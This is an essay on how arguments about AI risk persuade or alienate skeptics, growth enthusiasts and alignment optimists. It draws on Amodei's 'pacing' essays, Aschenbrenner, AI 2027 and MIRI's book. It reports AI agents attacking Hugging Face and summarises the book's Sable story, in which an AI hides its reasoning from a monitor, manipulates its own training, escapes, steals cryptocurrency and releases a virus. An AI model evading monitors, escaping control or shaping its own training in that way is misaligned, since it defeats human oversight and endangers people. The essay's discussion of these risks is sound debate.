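A listener can accept an argument about AI and still draw the opposite conclusion from the one the speaker intended, or reject it and trust the speaker less. Advocates rely heavily on four arguments that have each won some people over and put others off: that AGI is close, that alignment is very hard, that alignment is tractable with effort, and that AI is a national security matter.

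### "AGI is close"

Skeptics often suspect that people who say AGI is near are selling it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's extravagant claims about its technology but replaces the promised benefits with harms. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. Meta tells investors that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns of its power over people's minds repeats the sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

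Vinsel also thinks hype misdirects attention. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 essay in which he complains that academics who deplore the harms of technology then study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among the general public. Calling a warning hype also doesn't show that it is false, because a warning can help a company raise money and still be correct.

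The same warning can be much stronger evidence from one messenger than from another, because suspicion of the messenger limits how much it can persuade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a skeptic gives AGI within ten years a probability of 5%. She thinks AI executives would announce its approach 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it were not, because the announcement attracts investors. Hearing it from them should multiply her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her probability to about 7%. If she thought another speaker was just as likely to give the warning if AGI were coming, but only 10% likely to give it otherwise, hearing it from that speaker should multiply her odds by 9 and raise her probability to about 32%.

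Enthusiasts can hear the same news as a reason to build. On February 3, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that this remark could be read as trolling.

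Altman's history is at least partly right. Alton's *The end is nigh* also says that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's influence on Thiel's early investments in AI. But Hagey adds that Yudkowsky began as a proponent of accelerating the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Some of the influence that Altman credits may therefore have come from Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm instead of his later warnings, so the remark is a poor test of whether warnings speed AI up. It does suggest that people can accept Yudkowsky's view that AGI is possible and important without accepting that building it would be fatal.

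*Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave investors a reason to buy shares even if they accepted its warnings about AI. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together that is a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years, and he concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He warned about weak security at AI laboratories and about losing control of superintelligence, but he also forecast enormous spending on chips and electricity, from which investors could hope to profit. He then started an investment fund with the same name as the essay, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

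### "Alignment is very hard"

Evidence that developers cannot control their systems directly challenges what an alignment optimist believes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that careful developers can build powerful AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

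The attack did little damage, but Amodei argues that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, but neither concluded that it should stop.

The bacteria comparison also helps explain why the argument fails with skeptics. To someone who thinks today's models are still too limited to become AGI, the argument describes a hard problem in a machine that does not exist. She may accept every step and still see nothing urgent to do. She can also explain the year's hacks without reference to alignment. Alberto acknowledges in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that they may show ordinary negligence across the industry rather than autonomous behavior by an uncontrollable technology. A skeptic can support better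 security engineering to address that negligence without changing her mind about AGI.

Growth enthusiasts sometimes accept the danger and blame a particular company for it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in May 2025 that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry but that people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, quotes him worrying that a company might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and gave Anthropic's Claude as his example. His worry is close to the alignment claim, but it did not lead him to favor regulation. In August 2026 he compared a proposed body for testing models before release to the queue at a motor vehicle office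 and said that China would win if America set one up.

The argument that alignment is very hard can also sound like a claim to special authority, because it gives a company that considers itself unusually careful a reason to reach AGI first. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Amodei of wanting to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to *Should frontier AI development slow down* in The Indian Express.

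### "Alignment is tractable with effort"

Enthusiasts and alignment optimists are both more willing to listen to someone who thinks AI can go well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, and that good choices can make the risks "very small". He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

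Whether this argument supports slowing down depends on whether reducing the risk requires a delay. For the enthusiast who thinks AGI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay saves lives if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the probability is 2% and a year of safety research would halve it, the reduction is one percentage point, about 13 times the threshold. The delay would gain nothing if developers could get the same reduction by moving engineers to safety work without waiting. It would also gain nothing if nobody knew how to use the year to reduce the risk. In that case only a lasting halt would help, which is what *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advocates.

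A speaker who wants a temporary slowdown therefore has to say what the time is for. Amodei tries to do this by arguing that current models provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong in training, and that an extra year or two of studying it could greatly reduce the risk.

A growth-minded reader can still accept the essay's optimism without accepting its call for delay. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) supports "pacing" but says the aim is not to slow the AI race. It argues that companies should keep building data centers and more capable models, and should test those models thoroughly before general release, much as drug companies test medicines. This proposal leaves out much of the danger that prompted the essay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so a check before release would have come too late.

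People who are more worried than Amodei hear the reassurance as an evasion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi is frustrated that Amodei begins with AI's potential and asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Zvi thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to set an example for the industry. He considers even the best example so far "woefully inadequate". A campaign for a halt would have trouble using Amodei's argument, because Amodei grants that a responsible company may go ahead.

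Near-term skeptics have little reason to respond either way. Kapoor and Narayanan already think controlling AI does not look particularly hard, so hearing that it takes effort would probably confirm their preference for ordinary regulation.

### "This is a national security matter"

*Situational Awareness* also argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, guard their laboratories against spies, and eventually bring AGI development under a government project. Aschenbrenner considered controlling superintelligence an unsolved but solvable problem. A reader who accepts all of this has strong reasons to support tighter security but almost none to support a pause in AI development. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commission may well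 have reached that view without the essay, but its recommendation is an example of the policies this argument can lead to.

J.D. Vance's response to *AI 2027* raises the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published this scenario in April 2025. It follows an American company and a Chinese rival racing to build superintelligence, and Rodriguez and Cox say it ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The following month, Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not.

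*se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, contains two opposed readings of Vance's answer about a pause. Se gyges, a critic of the AI 2027 scenario, thinks the scenario failed completely if it was meant to make Vance take a pause seriously, because its thriller plot about China overshadowed its warning about safety. A commenter replies that American policymakers had wanted to beat China at every new technology for a decade, so it was a considerable success that the vice president did not dismiss a pause outright.

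The commenter is right on one point, because Vance gave his Paris speech about winning at AI two months before *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario did not introduce him to the race. It may have reinforced the idea or made him take loss of control more seriously. We can't tell which from his answer, because nobody recorded his view of a pause beforehand.

Vance was asking whether a pause would bind China, and Kokotajlo's team later published a scenario that tries to answer him. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of alignment work. That agreement might satisfy Vance, but it did not persuade a pro-growth newsletter. *FP! Week In Review #41* raises no major objection to the scenario's technology but rejects the agreement as absurd and says the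 plan returns to the mood of the 2023 calls for a pause.

### How different readers received *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, combines all four arguments. He begins with AI's benefits, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then says that AI is advancing drastically faster, that recent incidents show serious misalignment, and that more time would let developers reduce the danger. He assures readers that pacing AI development does not mean halting it and that the United States can keep its lead.

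The essay also recommends three measures. First, AI companies should give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones, provided each side can verify the other's compliance.

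Other AI executives mostly backed the general idea but only some of the requests, according to replies collected by The Indian Express. Altman agreed with pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and added that both open and closed models should thrive and that a handful of companies should not control AI. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

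Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He could therefore accept that a model might be too dangerous to release on time without accepting a limit on the whole industry's progress.

President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, but the White House was more receptive to outside scrutiny. Amodei later wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence, signed at the end of September, advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. A campaigner who asked only whether Trump supported the essay would have missed this openness to outside scrutiny.

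The promise to preserve America's lead hurt the plan's reception abroad. China's *Global Times*, in a passage that Alberto quotes, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. American hawks may insist on the restrictions, but the restrictions also make it easier for Beijing to see the whole plan as a way to keep China behind, which weakens the third request.

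Many critics focused on Amodei's motives. Sacks said the companies could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, and that demanding a preferred law in exchange would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply and questions the evaluators' independence. Sacks's reply underestimates the problem of acting alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so a company that slowed down by itself could quickly fall behind.

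People who want strict regulation were also suspicious, but for the opposite reason. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomes the call to slow down but warns that voluntary measures may prevent binding rules, and asks who would choose the evaluators. Sacks and Gomez worry that Anthropic will get the law it wants, while the Tribune worries that there will be no law, so reassuring one side tends to alarm the other.

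Amodei's sequel of November 30 is an example. It proposes mandatory testing, official power to block unsafe training, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies and that states could demand more. These terms largely answer the Tribune and spare small companies the cost of compliance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, still called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He objected that regulating only a few rich laboratories would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

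Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A delay that long should make the warning more credible to someone who suspects it is marketing, but should worry someone who cares most about beating China.

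Suspicious readers could point to other facts. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the one it wants the law to require. Its shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. The rise fits the theory that the plan would protect Anthropic from competitors, but one morning's trading cannot show why investors bought. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) interprets the whole proposal as self-interested, given that it came so soon after a stock market launch that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

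*America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (The Blaze, 2026) comes closest to doubting the technology. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive, so The Blaze calls for better evidence before anyone acts on the next warning. The comparison is weak, because OpenAI was not predicting that GPT-2 would cause a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack did happen. But listeners who remember a false alarm will discount the next warning, and a message that opens by announcing faster progress does nothing to address their doubt.

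The table compares the four arguments across the three audiences. "Documented" means someone in or close to the audience has reacted this way in public. The label doesn't indicate how common the reaction is, and most of these people have commercial or political interests. "Inferred" means the reaction follows from what the audience believes.

| Argument | Near-term AGI skeptics | Growth enthusiasts | Alignment optimists |
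|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI is close" | Repeats the industry's marketing (documented: Vinsel's charge) | A reason to build or invest (documented: Altman's remark, Aschenbrenner's fund) | Little news in itself, but faster progress leaves less time for safety work (documented: Amodei's first reason for pacing) |
| "Alignment is very hard" | A problem for a machine that does not exist yet (inferred) | A real danger, but the fault of one company and no reason for a regulator (documented: Sacks) | With incidents as evidence, a reason to slow down but not to stop (documented: Amodei, Altman) |
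| "Alignment is tractable with effort" | No need for emergency measures (inferred) | Keep building, and test before release (documented: the Observer article) | Agreement, and a reason to reject a halt (documented: Amodei's sequel) |
| "This is a national security matter" | A case for better defenses against misuse, whether or not AGI is near (inferred) | A reason to stay ahead of China (documented: Vance, Trump) | Slow down while protecting the lead over China (documented: Amodei) |

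## Stating the full danger to everyone in the same words

If every argument puts somebody off, an advocate may stop choosing among them and tell everyone what she believes. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this is also the most persuasive approach. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025).

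### Soares's case for courage

Soares made the argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He observes that people are good at picking up how a speaker feels about what he is saying. Listeners tend to treat extinction as an embarrassing idea if the speaker is visibly embarrassed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously if he treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Soares thinks speakers have good reason to be confident, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field all say the problem is real.

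He also thinks that people doubt a warning of extinction when it comes with a small request. It is odd to ask only for annual reports if AI is about to kill everyone, and people notice when something is "fishy". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a lobbyist who warns of extinction really expects it. She also thinks that a lobbyist who expects it has a 20% chance of asking only for a reporting rule, and that one with another motive has an 80% chance. If the lobbyist asks only for a reporting rule, she should divide her odds by four, which lowers the probability that he means what he says from 50% to 20%. The effect is much weaker for an adviser who puts the danger at 10% and wants reports to learn more, because his request fits his belief.

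Soares thinks officials are often more worried than their advisers assume. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself repeatedly and wipe out humanity, and that this process could start in as little as three years.

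Soares uses "courage" to describe a message's content, not its tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. He mainly criticizes advisers who fear superintelligence but talk about AI-assisted bioterrorism because it seems easier to accept. They use up the meeting on a lesser concern, may steer the official toward the wrong policy, and will be harder to believe when they come back a year later to say that everyone may die. If an adviser gives defense officials one account and a church group another, either audience can also look up what he told the other.

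Speakers can honestly describe the danger differently from MIRI, as long as each says the same thing to every audience. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says that most people in AI safety, including him, are uncertain and see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30% chance of catastrophe. He guesses that MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99%. People with Alexander's view would misrepresent it by repeating the book's title, but they can still be blunt. For example, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to Common Dreams.

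### What his evidence shows

Soares relies mostly on early readers' reactions to the book. He recalls that he and Yudkowsky asked only seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. The seventh said they had no time, which Soares concedes may have been a polite refusal.

Seven people are too few to tell us much about a profession. Even if MIRI had picked them at random, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share between 29% and 96% (at 95% confidence). MIRI chose whom to approach, so the real uncertainty is larger.

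The MIRI essay reports mixed responses from the other groups. Famous people who received cold emails, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, mostly didn't reply, but those contacted through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, responded well. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, although some officials praised the book in private. The response was therefore poor among the people policy advisers most need to persuade. The private praise is encouraging, but it suggests that these officials still expected that saying the same thing in public would hurt them.

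Endorsements also lack a baseline. Soares says some endorsers were initially quite skeptical, which would be better evidence, but he doesn't say how many or what changed their minds. A commenter on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends blurbs as a signal because not every book gets good ones from serious, recognizable people, though the commenter had checked only two others. That is a reasonable argument for picking up the book, but it isn't evidence of how an unwilling listener would react to it.

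The dinner is weak evidence for a similar reason. The official was already worried, so the story shows that the other guests misjudged their listener, but not that frankness changes minds. Soares's claim about confidence may also have cause and effect reversed, since speakers probably feel more confident in front of friendly listeners. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the same words delivered confidently or hesitantly, which the survey at the Harvard event did not do.

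Soares and his friends sometimes disagree about whether a reaction is a good sign. In January 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign because Cruz was being dismissive, but Soares was encouraged that Cruz was at least starting to think about the danger. Vance's answer about a pause encouraged him in a similar way. If private praise and a dismissive question both count in favor of plain speaking, it is hard to see what reaction would count against it.

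### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares draws another lesson from SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. He describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports, though the final text also required developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. While his friends were drafting the bill, he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts were mild, the legislature weakened them further, and Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in 2024.

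One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was just slightly too controversial and might have become law with a little less in it. Soares concluded that the message had not got through. He pointed to Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and to Vance, who said that it would entrench the big technology companies. Both seemed to him to be talking about an ordinary young industry whose leading firms wanted rules to keep out competitors. He thought a bill that asked mainly for paperwork had given them little reason to think otherwise.

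The veto isn't evidence for either theory over the other, because both explain it. Suppose the bill had a 70% chance of failing under either theory. Its failure then multiplies the odds between the theories by 0.7/0.7, or 1, so someone who began undecided should remain so. Soares acknowledges this in the MIRI essay. A test would require putting a weaker bill and a bolder one before the same legislature and governor at the same time. Newsom signed a milder transparency law, SB 53, in 2025, which fits the drafter's theory, but the debate about AI had changed by then.

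Soares and the drafter may be answering different questions. Soares has since recalled, while allowing for hindsight, that he expected a bolder bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. The drafter wanted to know what would pass. Both could be right, since legislators can learn what a bill's authors fear even if the bill loses votes. Soares's critics also doubt that a stricter bill would have won over anyone who mattered, because AI companies and investors had lobbied against the mild one.

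The drafter partly conceded in 2025, telling Soares that the endorsements coming in for the book were "slightly breaking" a model of the Overton window, the range of positions people can take in public without seeming extreme. But the drafter cautioned that even if frankness worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023. Some people who follow Washington attribute most of the shift to improvements in AI itself. Soares replies that he found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers had done much to change what officials would discuss.

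### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a message

The book puts Soares's advice into practice. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. It presents the danger as extinction from the cover onward, and it comes from two researchers at a nonprofit that has no AI product to sell.

The book's central claim is narrower than its title. In a sentence quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the book predicts disaster if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a condition the title omits. Some AI safety researchers who would recommend the book to beginners still object to treating the narrower claim as support for the broader one. They argue that superintelligence may be decades away, and that by then researchers may have spent years working with powerful AI and correcting its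 failures. The title is justified only if that experience would not save us, and these critics think the book does little to show this.

The middle of the book is a story, presented as an illustration, not a forecast. As Alexander summarizes it, a company called DeepAI builds an AI named Sable that gets smarter when it runs on more chips. DeepAI sets Sable to work on hard mathematics problems using all its chips at once, while a smaller AI monitors Sable's reasoning for forbidden plans. Sable develops a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognize and uses it to plan an escape. It then manipulates its own training so that the weaker version DeepAI releases to the public will share the goal of escaping.

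Copies of the public version find one another, steal cryptocurrency and rent computers. Sable later releases a virus that feels like a light cold but after a month gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Humanity hands over more and more computing power to search for cures. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent, and people die either because it kills them or as a side effect of its industry.

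The authors mainly want an international treaty to halt AI progress. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want an international authority to monitor any cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want to ban publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Countries would enforce the treaty by bombing data centers if necessary, even if a rogue state threatened nuclear war in response. Alexander says the authors expect the halt to last decades.

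For now, they ask officials only to signal that they would be open to such a treaty if enough other major powers agreed. They ask everyone else to talk to people they know, protest and vote. The request to officials shows that a modest first step need not look suspicious if the speaker says openly what it is meant to lead to.

### Readers the book missed

The book spends most of its effort on why a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with ours. Alexander praises that part but asks, "is this the step that most people doubt?" The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, argues that it isn't, and that most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't believe anyone can or will build superintelligence, not because they are convinced it would turn out well. Near-term skeptics have this doubt, so an argument about misaligned goals can do little to raise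 their estimate of the danger.

Alexander thinks many listeners hold back for a different reason. They hear of several possible catastrophes, from collapsing birth rates to the death of the bees, and cannot investigate them all. Any of these would be hugely disruptive if true, so they wait for stronger evidence. He admits he does this too. The habit spares people from worrying about disasters that never come, such as the worst predicted effects of overpopulation, but it failed them in early 2020, when COVID was still mostly confined to China. A book for these readers would spend less time on how AI acquires strange goals and more on why they should make an exception for AI to a habit that usually serves them well.

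Other readers expect a superintelligence to be a much better version of ChatGPT, able to help cure cancer but without plans of its own. The Argument says most of the intelligent disagreement is about this point. The book assumes that developers cannot build something smarter than people without also giving it long-term goals, but barely argues for it. The reviewer thinks companies are trying to build systems that act independently, so the assumption may well be true, but it is the one these readers most need to see defended.

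Alignment optimists will probably object to another gap in the book's argument. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says the book gives only two sentences to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yet the book warns that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". If progress is more gradual, developers can learn from a series of weaker systems and will have more than one attempt. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, because without a sudden jump she cannot see why every current attempt to make AI safe must fail.

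Collier also accuses the book of using evidence selectively. It cites Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of AI developing in strange ways, but doesn't mention that developers have since made such hostility very rare. Collier was writing in September 2025, and her point holds better for chatbots than for agents. The attack on Hugging Face could now be cited as evidence for the book's argument, and an optimist would find it harder to dismiss. But the optimist would also ask why the lessons from that attack can't help with the next system, and the book's answer is still that future AI will be too different.

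The Sable story poses its own difficulty for these readers because its plot depends on a new technique that suddenly makes one AI much more capable. Alexander calls this an unjustified assumption that happens to produce the authors' version of events instead of the moderates'. He also thinks each twist gives readers another chance to find the whole thing crazy. He prefers the duller story of *AI 2027*, in which people gradually hand control to AI because it makes economic sense. He worked on that scenario, so he is not neutral, but his complaint about extra assumptions is fair, because every added event makes a story less probable even if it makes it more vivid.

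Growth enthusiasts are being asked to accept far more than a one-year delay. If AGI would prevent one death in ten, a 30-year halt would lead to about 180 million more deaths. By the earlier calculation, the halt would be worth that loss only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 2.25 percentage points. An enthusiast who puts the total danger at 1% would reject the halt even if it were certain to work. Someone who puts it at 10% could accept the halt if they thought it would remove most of the danger and cause no comparable harm. On these numbers, a person could support the halt without anything like MIRI's near-certainty, so MIRI may be making its case harder by arguing for more confidence than its policy requires.

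The book's style put off some readers who accept much of its argument. Transformer's reviewer found the prose smug and tortuous, and thought the book described its policies in the most shocking way possible, talking plainly about bombing data centers when it could have pointed out that threats of force stand behind all international agreements. A commenter under the review found the book quite readable, though he had read a lot of Yudkowsky before. General readers also differed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Datta (2026) told readers of an Indian business newspaper that the book's first part brought great clarity to the subject. In *Book review*, Williams (2026), who writes about the environment, called the title hyperbolic and said the book had not been on his reading list.

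Most of the detailed reviews come from people who already knew the debate. Collier says she can't guess whether newcomers will find the book convincing. A step in the argument that bores an expert may be new to a reader who has never used a chatbot, so experts' complaints are a better guide to the argument's gaps than to its effect on the public.

### Objections and MIRI's replies

Moderates and MIRI both hold their views sincerely and don't want to change them for the sake of public relations, but Alexander finds it suspicious that each side also thinks its own view makes for better public relations. Moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI expects a public tired of carefully tested phrases to respond to a clear warning. Each side has an obvious motive to believe its approach works, because then it doesn't have to choose between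 honesty and influence. Both could be right about different listeners, since an official who has to defend a policy in committee may want something a voter doesn't.

Many critics say that MIRI is too certain. Soares usually replies that eminent scientists share the concern, but they support a weaker claim than his. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Citing him is a good answer to someone who thinks the whole subject is a fringe worry, but not to someone who accepts a 15% risk and doubts that everyone dies. Soares could reply that he is honest about his own estimate and that others should be honest about theirs. If they are, the public will hear several numbers, and advocates will have to explain why serious disagreement among experts is still a reason to act.

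Moderates also fear that they will lose access to officials if they talk frankly about extinction. MIRI can point to some evidence against this. MIRI (2025) reported that it was spending increasing time with policymakers in Washington, and that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* reports that the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that has since closed, held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. The group had drafted an ambitious bill that included emergency powers, but it also brought smaller proposals on matters such as whistleblower protection, so the meetings do not show how a group with only the ambitious bill would have fared. They also do not show that anyone changed their mind.

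A treaty to halt AI may also have too few supporters to matter. The Argument reports that Yudkowsky thinks nearly the opposite. Americans dislike AI, so he thinks a warning that AI seems set to end life on Earth is more popular with a call for governments to ban it than with a request for voluntary audits. The reviewer says she doesn't know who is right about public opinion.

Polls from 2026 support part of Yudkowsky's reply. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But someone can want safety rules and still oppose a ban, and support for a ban may fall when people hear what enforcing it would require.

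Cooperation with China is one of those parts. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese* reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of AI safety with two Chinese experts, Fox News said he was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Psychologists separately worry that extinction messages may lead people to turn away rather than act.

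### Sales, coverage and legislation by late 2026

The book reached the New York Times bestseller lists soon after it came out in September 2025. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported it at seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. These rankings suggest that several thousand people probably bought the book within a short time, but they don't show how many of those people were already worried, and MIRI's supporters had made a deliberate effort to order early.

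Yudkowsky and Soares took the same warning to different political audiences. Soares told The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* that companies are on course to build machines smarter than any human, and that this would probably end humanity. A month after their book appeared, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti cites the letter as a sign of growing momentum. He runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. The signatures show that the message can attract people from opposite parties, but they don't show how many others it put off.

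News coverage in September 2026 was less favorable to warnings from inside the industry. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* discussed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. The article granted that he might be sincere but pointed out that such warnings excite investors and that Anthropic was about to go public. Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons.

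These writers were reacting to people who run AI companies or work for them. The accusation of marketing fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI sells no AI and wants the companies to stop. Coxon spoke as bluntly as Soares would want, but that evidently did not remove suspicion about Coxon's employer.

Legislators have moved closest to MIRI's position. On September 23, 2026, Sanders introduced a Senate bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the House the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would also pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, but the book's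 demands go further, especially on research and military enforcement. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP had introduced a bill on September 8 to ban superintelligence, with support from several parties.

Sanders was talking about loss of control before the book came out. In a mid-2025 Gizmodo interview, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI 'Doomsday Scenario' That Worries Top Experts*, he said that very knowledgeable people worried that humans would be unable to control the technology. According to *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*, members of both parties had unexpectedly raised AGI and existential risk at a House hearing the month before. The book therefore cannot have started these politicians' concern, but their remarks support Soares's belief that politicians were readier for the subject than advisers thought.

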